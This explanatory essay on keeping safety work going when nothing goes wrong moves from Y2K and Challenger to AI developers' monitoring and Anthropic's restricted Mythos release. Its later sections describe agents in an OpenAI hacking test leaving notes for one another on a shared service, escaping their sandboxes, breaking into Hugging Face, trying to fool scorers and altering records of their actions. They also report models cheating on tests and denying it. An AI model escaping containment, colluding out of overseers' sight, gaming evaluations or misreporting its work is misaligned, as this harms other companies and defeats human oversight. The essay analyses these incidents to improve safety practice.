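The best-known public argument over a non-event concerned the Year 2000 computer problem. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a person's age, a debt or a delivery date. Banks, utilities, airlines and governments spent the late 1990s finding and fixing this code. Some programmers expanded the dates to four digits, while others used a cheaper method that made programs treat low numbers as years in the 2000s. Estimates of the worldwide cost were around $300 billion.

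On 1 January 2000, planes flew, lights stayed on and cash machines worked. Many people decided the Y2K danger had been a hoax, and many programmers replied that nothing had happened because they had done their jobs.

Tests beforehand had shown that some of the danger was real. When the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one assembly plant forward to the end of 1999, the security system shut down and wouldn't let anyone out. Some errors also got through. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. American intelligence agencies lost the ability to process some satellite data for several hours.

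Sceptics point to countries and firms that did much less. Italy, Russia and South Korea had few serious failures despite comparatively late or limited preparations. By one estimate, about 1.5 million small businesses in the United States did nothing to prepare, and few reported serious trouble. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that many organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

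Many organizations that seemed unprotected were partly protected, so comparing them with protected ones is weaker evidence than it would normally be. A small shop that installed an ordinary software update got repairs its supplier had made for larger customers. Countries that started late could use tools and lists of faults that others had paid to develop. Some of these countries also depended less on computers. In addition, a business that fixed a faulty invoice in January had no reason to tell anyone.

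The comparison still damages the case for the most cautious spending. If unrepaired equipment had been as dangerous as the gloomiest forecasters claimed, the less prepared countries should have had far more trouble than they did. Large banks probably did need to repair their central systems, where an error could have affected millions of accounts before staff noticed. Checking every lift and photocopier was probably much less worthwhile. Because the value of the work could vary this much, it makes little sense to argue about whether the total bill was justified.

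### When support ought to fall

Officials had good personal reasons to overspend on the year-2000 problem. They were unlikely to lose their jobs for checking too many machines, but an official who had decided to wait would have taken the blame for any failure. An uneventful record can end a safety budget too early, but incentives like these can also prolong one after the danger has passed.

Ending routine smallpox vaccination in the United States was the right response to success. The country's last outbreak was in 1949, but doctors kept vaccinating children routinely until 1972. In 1968 alone, complications of the vaccine killed nine Americans. The programme had some justification while travellers could still bring smallpox in from abroad, but that risk was falling as other countries eliminated the disease.

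The decision to stop rested partly on searches for the disease itself, which health workers were finding in fewer and fewer places, as well as on the absence of deaths. At NASA, by contrast, the number of lost shuttles stayed at zero while the damage to the rings got worse. Early signs such as disease cases and ring damage are a better guide to whether to cut a safety budget than years without an accident.

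### Keeping attention in quiet periods

Near-miss reports are the most common way to collect such signs. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which companies that analysed reports and acted on them had fewer serious accidents afterwards. Companies that do this conscientiously probably take other precautions too, which may explain part of the reduction.

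The scheme also fails if staff don't recognize a near miss. Nurses interviewed for *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* considered near misses part of the daily routine and saw no reason to report them. One nurse with 12 years' experience said errors she had habitually overlooked no longer seemed important. The experiments on framing suggest that managers should ask what would have happened with slightly worse luck, instead of praising staff for a good outcome.

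According to ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study by Peter Madsen and colleagues found that NASA recognized more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's importance. The finding is about recognizing near misses, which helps only if someone then fixes the problem.

A Du Pont team turned its maintenance model into a role-playing game so that people could experience the delay, with players who cut maintenance enjoying low costs for a while before their plant began to fail. Mechanics who played the plant manager often made the same cuts they complained about at work. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Repenning and Sterman report that maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't.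 Pumps at the participating plants also became reliable faster. The plants weren't assigned at random, so the ones that joined may have had more committed managers.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which might have ended the programme if managers hadn't already seen the same rise in the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three quarters. These figures come largely from people involved in the programme, and there was no comparison group. Repenning and Sterman found that leaders of the successful programmes they studied often reserved the time and money saved for further improvement.

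Safety campaigns can counter pressure to cut costs, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while they continued. He was also wary of adding a larger margin, because people tend to use it up, as drivers may when better brakes lead them to drive faster. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. NASA could have done more of this before 1986. Thiokol's engineers had too little test data to say how the rings would behave in the cold, and their managers treated that gap as a reason to launch. At a televised hearing after the accident, Feynman squeezed a piece of the rubber in a clamp, put it in a glass of iced water, and showed that it didn't spring back when he released it.

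## The routine safety work of AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have to decide from incomplete test data whether a new model is safe to release, much as Thiokol's managers did with the *Challenger* launch. Between releases, they try to prevent people from misusing their models and the models from causing damage on their own. The public doesn't see when a would-be hacker gives up or a reviewer rejects dangerous code.

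### From release tests to incident response

Before a release, testers try to find out what harm people could do with a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave hacking tasks to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Some were puzzles that required breaking into a system to find hidden text, and others were simulated multi-step attacks. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model did better than earlier models on both, especially the simulated attacks.

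One test result can mislead because the same model may behave differently the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on fields such as nuclear power to suggest what else to measure. A reliable system should behave the same way under the same conditions, cope when they change, fail in predictable ways and do limited harm when it fails. For example, a tester might reword one request many times or check whether the system hands a task to a person when it should.

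After releasing a model, developers filter out some dangerous requests, look for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible. The filters can also block people with good reasons for asking, so Anthropic turns some filters off for verified security professionals.

Other precautions apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how a typical developer controls the agents that work on its own software. The developer restricts what the agents can access and guards its models against theft. A person normally has to approve an agent's code before it becomes part of the company's software. Automated monitors check records of the agents' work, and staff read a small share of them closely. Employees can also report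 worrying behaviour for others to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues filled some gaps in the documents with assumptions, so a particular developer may not do all of this.

According to OpenAI figures reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand, one such monitor covered tens of millions of the company's internal coding sessions over five months. No real session set off the most serious kind of alert, which is for behaviour such as a model scheming against its developer. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many because employees were deliberately provoking bad behaviour.

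By the rule of three, ten million sessions without a top-level alert put the rate of such alerts probably below 1 in 3 million. The rate of scheming could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported, which is a useful check if there were many reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have had a 6% chance of catching them all. Employees also probably notice the same obvious cases as the monitor. The deliberate tests could provide better evidence, because the testers know what they did and can count how often the monitor missed it.

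### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can't examine most of this work, but they know a good deal about Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

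The company didn't release the model to the public. It gave access to organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, recorded more than 10,000 serious flaws that about 50 partners had found in their own software. With a new Anthropic model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The new model was still unavailable to the public because, according to the report, no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse.

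Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the restriction could only allow time for repairs.

Outsiders can best check how well people used that time in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It pays outside security firms to check the flaws its models find, but sends some reports to maintainers unchecked. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the first public figures for reports and repairs, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

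| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. The number of reported flaws not known to be repaired tripled to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, although some reports will turn out to be mistaken or not worth acting on.

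One repaired flaw was in wolfSSL, cryptography software that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine and run a convincing fake of a bank's site. Nobody can know whether a criminal would have found it. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The bank's case is much better evidence of prevention because the fraud was already under way.

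All these reports make work for people. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, looks after more than a million lines of code, mostly alone and as a hobby. One night he received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanning service. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) says he found no false alarms among them. His project's policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours. At Mozilla, more than 100 developers had spent about two months on the Firefox repairs.

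The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. They rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the same service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. Both figures could be right, because the firms didn't review every report maintainers received and count a real bug as confirmed even if its maintainers don't think it is worth fixing.

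VulnCheck, a security company, also contrasts the 37,966 candidates with only 217 fixes. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the candidates. The 217 also includes only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 repairs. Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's figures in *Glasswing* and found some of the criticism sound and some of it a misreading. He adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own software without appearing in the count. If those repairs are the project's main benefit, outsiders have little way of measuring it.

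### How dangerous was the model?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between two skills a hacker needs, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack.

Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at the second skill. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who thought the two models were equal had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both scored near the maximum.

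The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms.

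The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Researchers could settle much of this dispute by giving an older model the same code and budget.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. If those abilities became widely available, defenders would probably have to patch software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. That supports holding the model back for a while, even if it was no better than its predecessors at finding flaws.

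### Explanations for the quiet

By 9 November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, and knew of attackers using only two. It took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but there are several possible explanations:

- The restriction worked, and defenders repaired the important flaws before attackers had comparable tools.
- Most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, who would have ignored them anyway.
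- Anthropic normally keeps the details secret until a repair is available or a deadline has passed, so attackers learned of many flaws too late.
- Attackers have easier methods, such as the hacked email account and spoof calls in the bank fraud.
- Some attacks have happened, but nobody has detected or recorded them yet.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and two attacks are too few to show which. If attackers normally used 1% of published flaws, they would use about four of the 442 on average, with an 18% chance of using two or fewer. The count also leaves out attacks through flaws that Anthropic didn't find.

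Sceptics pointed out that the public launch of GPT-5.5 had not caused a catastrophe either. This is some evidence against the worst fears, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was much weaker at building attacks than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had restricted.

Later data should be more informative. If secrecy has kept attackers from using these flaws, they should start using more of them as deadlines pass and details of the unrepaired ones become public. If the flaws are mostly useless to attackers, publication should make little difference. If the repairs mattered, then once attackers have models this capable, the partners' software should suffer fewer attacks than similar unscanned software.

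### What high-reliability researchers would have developers do

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles to AI before these agents existed. He argued that people and AI should together form a high-reliability organization. The AI would look for near misses and anomalies in its own behaviour and in the work of the people around it, and use information about their expertise to send each problem to the right person.

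He also thought organizations should not use AI where the people around it can't work reliably. In 15 trials at public events, face recognition helped the South Wales Police catch 234 wanted people, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, 91% of the total. Officers at an event might have time to check each alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed would not have time to check one from her body camera.

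False alarms are also a problem for his boldest suggestion, that an AI should be able to halt operations when it detects complacency or hubris in the team. Aircraft carriers can let any sailor stop flight operations partly because sailors rarely do.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied high-reliability research to AI companies and urged them to build strong safety cultures. Later proposals are more specific, and some would build the principles into groups of AI agents. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), Xian, Gabison and colleagues suggest that some agents could act as safety guards or compliance officers and criticize the work of others. They expect this to require more capable agents, and monitoring to take more resources as the system grows.

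Such checks would be weakest if the agents shared blind spots, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Two agents running on the same model could easily miss the same error.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) propose that safety teams be able to delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Before each release, staff would imagine that it had gone badly wrong and work out which decisions could have led to the failure. Managers would answer safety objections in writing, which might have helped Thiokol's engineers. Earlier successful releases would be treated as "precedent rather than proof", so each more capable model would need its own safety evidence. They cite the July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped containment and broke into another company's systems.

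The developers' published safety frameworks are vague about who can call a halt. Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority that could expand a model's use before an audit, but none that could restrict it. Developers may have assigned that job internally without saying so, but outsiders can't confirm that anyone at these companies can call a halt, as even the most junior sailor can on an aircraft carrier's deck.

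In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts audit whole companies, including how they make safety decisions, with access to confidential records. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since a new model or a change to its software can make a report outdated within days. They think the two most demanding of their four levels of audit are not yet feasible.

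Independent checks seem to be rare in safety research too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is small enough that the true share could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone.

A developer could adopt all this on paper and change very little. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component a company can install and recommends making particular people responsible for questioning safety claims. None of these proposals comes with evidence that it reduces harm at an AI developer.

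Developers could easily collect some of that evidence by planting harmless faults in agents' code, randomly assigning reviewers to the usual procedure or a new one, and counting how many faults each group caught. Hospitals can't run this experiment on real patients, and they have to wait much longer for results.

### What studying successful work would mean

Safety-II researchers would probably start with the millions of coding sessions that set off no alert. They could sample them for moments when a programmer interrupted an agent, narrowed its task or rejected its code, then ask her what she had noticed. When staff contained an incident early, investigators would ask what had made that possible, as well as what had gone wrong.

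*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed agent runs, though without using Hollnagel's name for the idea. It analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 office and computing tasks three times. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, which differences in model ability or task difficulty can't explain.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that most of the successful runs had used, then scored each run from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the list. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, but the scores did not clearly differ in the first half of a run. After an agent used a tool that was not on the list, its next choice was about 23 percentage points more likely to be off the list too.

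Hollnagel would expect success and failure to look alike at first, but the successful runs in this study stuck more closely to a common pattern, which fits less well with his view of variability as a source of safety. Departing from the pattern may also be a result of trouble rather than its cause, because an agent that is already struggling may try unusual tools. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that matched the list least were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting runs at random would test this more directly. A successful run may also be unsafe, since an agent could finish its task by deleting something it shouldn't have touched.

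Carlucci and colleagues came closer to a Safety-II study of a developer. They used Hollnagel's mapping method to ask how a company's controls could weaken even if every part worked acceptably.

In one scenario, staff grant a few more exceptions each month, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same hours. Each change is reasonable by itself, but they all weaken the controls at the same time. Removing a rule only because it has never caught anything is the same mistake as cutting a safety team because nothing has gone wrong. In another scenario, a reviewer reads an agent's explanation before its code, then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

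These scenarios are plausible, but nobody has shown that they happen. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled work-as-imagined, because they relied on published documents, whereas Hollnagel's method calls for watching people work. The method also assumes that machines vary little, which isn't true of AI agents, so they set that assumption aside. An AI model suggested some of the scenarios they considered.

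They recommend that developers track how long staff take to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force. These numbers could show controls weakening during a year without incidents. Safety-II appears to be untested inside an AI developer. A first test would be to watch reviewers at work and compare what they do with what the published frameworks describe.

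## Whether the idea fits AI developers

Frontier AI developers have much in common with the organizations the Berkeley group studied. Their technology could do severe damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models are reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control", meaning people might be unable to stop them. The systems are also complex, because thousands of AI agents can run at once on shared computers and services. Much also depends on daily judgement, since someone on call has to decide whether an odd alert is a reason to stop an experiment.

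In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff made several decisions of this kind, and for weeks no visible harm followed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's hacking tests, agents try to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI ran it with many of its usual safeguards off to see the most its models could do, so it relied on isolation to prevent harm. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI intended to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But many sandboxes installed software through one shared internal service, which could reach the internet.

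During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another on the shared service, which became an improvised message board. They also found ways to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a chronology of what staff noticed:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the board |
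| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
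| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff stopped the test and connected it to the break-in |

The July repairs had wiped the message board, but by 8 July agents had made another. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion when it found Hugging Face credentials in files they had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced those credentials.

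Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but it didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

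OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running on these tests. The clean record of its coding monitor was therefore no evidence about the tests, where the danger was. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

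OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That test was fairly easy to pass because the company already knew what to look for. The outside investigation didn't cover OpenAI's detection and response, so it can't confirm the company's account of the missed signals.

### What each school would say of the quiet weeks

Weick and Sutcliffe would probably start with the alert of 27 June. Staff noticed a weak signal and traced it to the right cause, but decided it didn't justify stopping. People elsewhere in the company had seen the message board a month earlier, but their knowledge didn't shape the response in July. This is close to the failure that deference to expertise is supposed to prevent.

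Perrow would ask how many other alerts the on-call staff handled that month. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number, and the right decision depends partly on it. If they had hundreds like this one, stopping for each would have halted the research. Even so, pausing one test is much less disruptive than shutting down a reactor, and it would almost certainly have disrupted OpenAI's work less than the training pause that followed the incident.

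A Safety-II researcher might be more interested in the repair of 5 July. Staff restored a broken service, closed a security hole, told the software's maker about it and had the tests running again within days, so by ordinary standards the repair went well. But it also erased the message board, the best evidence of a larger problem. Reading a sample of uneventful runs in June could have revealed that agents assumed to be working alone (work-as-imagined) were leaving each other notes (work-as-done).

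Hollnagel would also want to know about the agents that behaved well. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. Some others read the board, reasoned that the activity was unethical and left. OpenAI could learn from what differed in those runs.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory and argues that people should treat small accidents they can understand as a gift. It compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm prompted the creation of the first computer emergency response team within weeks, but an international network of such teams took more than a decade to build. One of the independent investigators was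 less hopeful, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident might be the last major warning anyone gets.

The incident has some features of a normal accident. A routine service linked systems that its designers thought were separate, and more than 50 agents found the new message board within hours. But Perrow didn't apply the term to accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes. OpenAI had more than six weeks of warnings and hadn't switched on its monitors for these tests, so calling this a normal accident seems too forgiving. A commentary in Lawfare made a related complaint, that the company's first disclosure presented the escape as a sign of the models' ability instead of as negligence.

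Leveson's approach explains the most here. Agents that could reach a shared service with internet access were already in a hazardous state, even if nobody knew of a flaw in it. Engineers could have asked in advance what would happen if an agent took over the service. OpenAI has since removed the service from its sandboxes and is adding separate barriers, so that one failure doesn't give an agent a way out. It could also have removed many of the impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack.

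Design alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agents used flaws nobody had known about. A developer that tests for unknown abilities can't list in advance everything a model might do with them, so it also needs people who will stop a test that looks odd.

### How AI developers differ from carriers and reactors

Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thinks such escapes are closer to industrial accidents than to the usual cyber disasters. In *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), he compares them to a chemical release that spreads beyond the plant into the community. But AI developers lack some of the conditions that made high reliability possible on aircraft carriers and at nuclear reactors.

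An aircraft carrier's crew changes constantly, but the ship and its basic procedures last for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the security start-up Gray Swan, lists five models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If a model runs for three months without a serious incident before its developer replaces it, then by the rule of three, those months can rule out only a rate above about one serious incident a month.

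Developers can partly compensate by repeating tests under different conditions to see which precautions matter, which no reactor crew could do with Three Mile Island. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July, and later built a test to measure how often a model attacked the infrastructure around it. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and controls that customers' versions have.

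The same result shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on its surroundings, which makes tests harder to interpret. Models may also behave differently because of the test itself. In July, agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them, and at least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. By contrast, the misleading indicator that confused operators at Three Mile Island was a design fault that engineers could correct once they knew about it.

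One of Hollnagel's main methods is to ask people how they really do their work. This works less well with AI agents, which may not answer truthfully. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Developers can ask their own staff, but they need independent records of what the agents did.

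AI developers also face different outside pressures. Air traffic controllers gain no competitive advantage by letting aircraft fly closer together, but an AI developer that spends an extra month on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Diablo Canyon's regulator sent inspectors before anything went wrong, whereas much of the official pressure on OpenAI came after the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

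Developers sometimes slow down despite competition. Axios also reported that OpenAI was delaying its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. But organizations often slow down after an accident, so the delay is weak evidence of what developers do when nothing seems wrong.

The most basic difference may be that nobody has agreed what a safe state looks like for an AI agent. A controller can see whether two aircraft are less than five miles apart, but developers have no equivalent measure of how close an agent is to causing harm. OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes want a capable agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide during training which shortcuts to discourage. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases by how far an agent exceeded its instructions and how much it concealed. These scores help compare past incidents, but they don't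 give staff a limit to stay within.

Weick's compensating changes keep something steady, such as the distance between aircraft. Without an agreed measure of safety, staff at an AI developer can make many adjustments and not know whether they are making things safer or less safe. Nobody can yet say whether a developer is a high-reliability organization either, because nobody knows how many serious accidents to expect.

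### Drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues argue that developers are likely to drift towards an accident even if everyone involved means well. They draw four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The Hugging Face incident supports some of them better than others:

| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence from the incident |
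|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger | No clear sign: staff resumed tests quickly, but the reason may not have been commercial |
| False assurance from past success | Each uneventful run or release becomes an argument for the next | Some: OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and trusted it |
| Structural secrecy | Division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them | Strong: one team saw the message board in May, but its significance was not apparent to leaders in July |
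| Erosion of independent oversight | Inspectors come to rely on the company they inspect | Little: the independent investigators arrived only after the break-in |

The last mechanism fits Boeing better than it fits AI. American regulators had overseen Boeing for decades and had gradually let the company's own employees do much of the certification work. Barkett and colleagues describe the oversight of AI as embryonic, so there has been little to erode. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms operate but don't establish how often they end in disaster.

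Others had already applied Vaughan's idea to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) recommended security researcher Johann Rehberger's essay about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI will read. Willison had long worried that nobody would take the problem seriously until it caused an expensive, well-publicized loss.

Telling drift from learning is harder. Safety researchers have left AI companies in protest, and the companies have rewritten their safety policies. Barkett and colleagues admit that these facts fit both normalization of deviance and organizations learning under difficult conditions. They propose studying many policy revisions to tell which is happening. If developers are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for action should become stricter or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal,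 the language should become more permissive, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and clauses that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

Anthropic's policy is an obvious case on which to test the idea. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had become dangerously capable.

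The change seems to count as evidence of normalization, because it made the policy more permissive and the main reason was competition. The point about tests is closer to learning, although uncertainty about a danger could equally justify a stricter rule.

The change also fits a possibility that the test leaves out, that a company deliberately accepts one risk to reduce another. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA did not see that their standard was slipping, whereas Anthropic changed its standard openly and defended the change, which looks more deliberate. Whether the decision was right depends on what Anthropic's rivals would have done during a pause, which we can't learn from the wording of a policy. The company's later behaviour is also mixed evidence, since two months after the change it kept Mythos Preview from the public, at some disadvantage to itself.

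A single revision can't show much, and even a large collection would be hard to interpret. When developers release models days apart, almost any revision will come soon after a competitor's release, so the timing alone is weak evidence. OpenAI tightened its rules after July, following new safety information, as one would expect from a company that was learning. But NASA also tightened its rules after *Challenger* and later came to accept falling foam. Revisions made in quiet periods are more informative.

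KQED mentions a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, that many are quietly abandoning safety commitments. To show drift, researchers would also need to count the commitments that companies added or strengthened. Coders could judge which of two versions of a passage is stricter without knowing which company wrote them or when.

### Safety as a property of the whole organization

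In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that most work on AI safety is misdirected because it concentrates on improving the model, adding filters or completing audits, as if safety were a problem to solve once. They draw on Leveson's view that safety depends on how people, machines, incentives and rules interact. They say an organization has to maintain it through "continual effort and activity, management and repair". This is close to Weick's idea, although they place more weight on design than he did.

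One of their examples is an American health-care model used to choose patients for extra help. It measured how ill patants were by the past cost of their care. Black patients had received less care than others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias, and the model may have predicted costs accurately. The harm came from the organization's choice to predict cost, so more accurate predictions of cost wouldn't have fixed it.

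Kroll and colleagues also reject the focus on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. They see such scenarios as speculation about future inventions that distracts from harm in real systems. The Hugging Face incident supports their view of organizations, because a shared service, impossible tasks, missing monitors and a warning that didn't reach the right people all contributed to the agents' escape. But it weakens their case for setting loss of control aside, since hundreds of agents attacked another company without human direction.

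AI developers don't seem to need to choose between preventing unfair treatment of patients and preventing agents from escaping control. Safety engineers start by listing the losses they want to prevent, and the list can include both. The technology is changing so fast that it would be risky to leave out escaping agents because they sound speculative.

If safety belongs to the whole organization, it may be slow to build. Some people who worry about advanced AI conclude that developers should start now, because they can't become highly reliable in the few months before a dangerous model is ready. Genesis Health System, which runs hospitals in Iowa, reported that it took eight or nine years to eliminate serious safety events. The Berkeley researchers also expected the Soviet navy to need years of practice with its first large carrier. A developer that took eight years would release many generations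 of models before it finished.

On this argument, the hardest thing to learn is how to stop a project. Everyone with influence over it has to be ready to halt it, perhaps indefinitely. During a long halt, staff have nothing to do and fear for their jobs, and the best researchers are tempted to join a competitor. Unless staff have accepted the reasons beforehand, managers will find it awkward to call a halt and even harder to maintain one.

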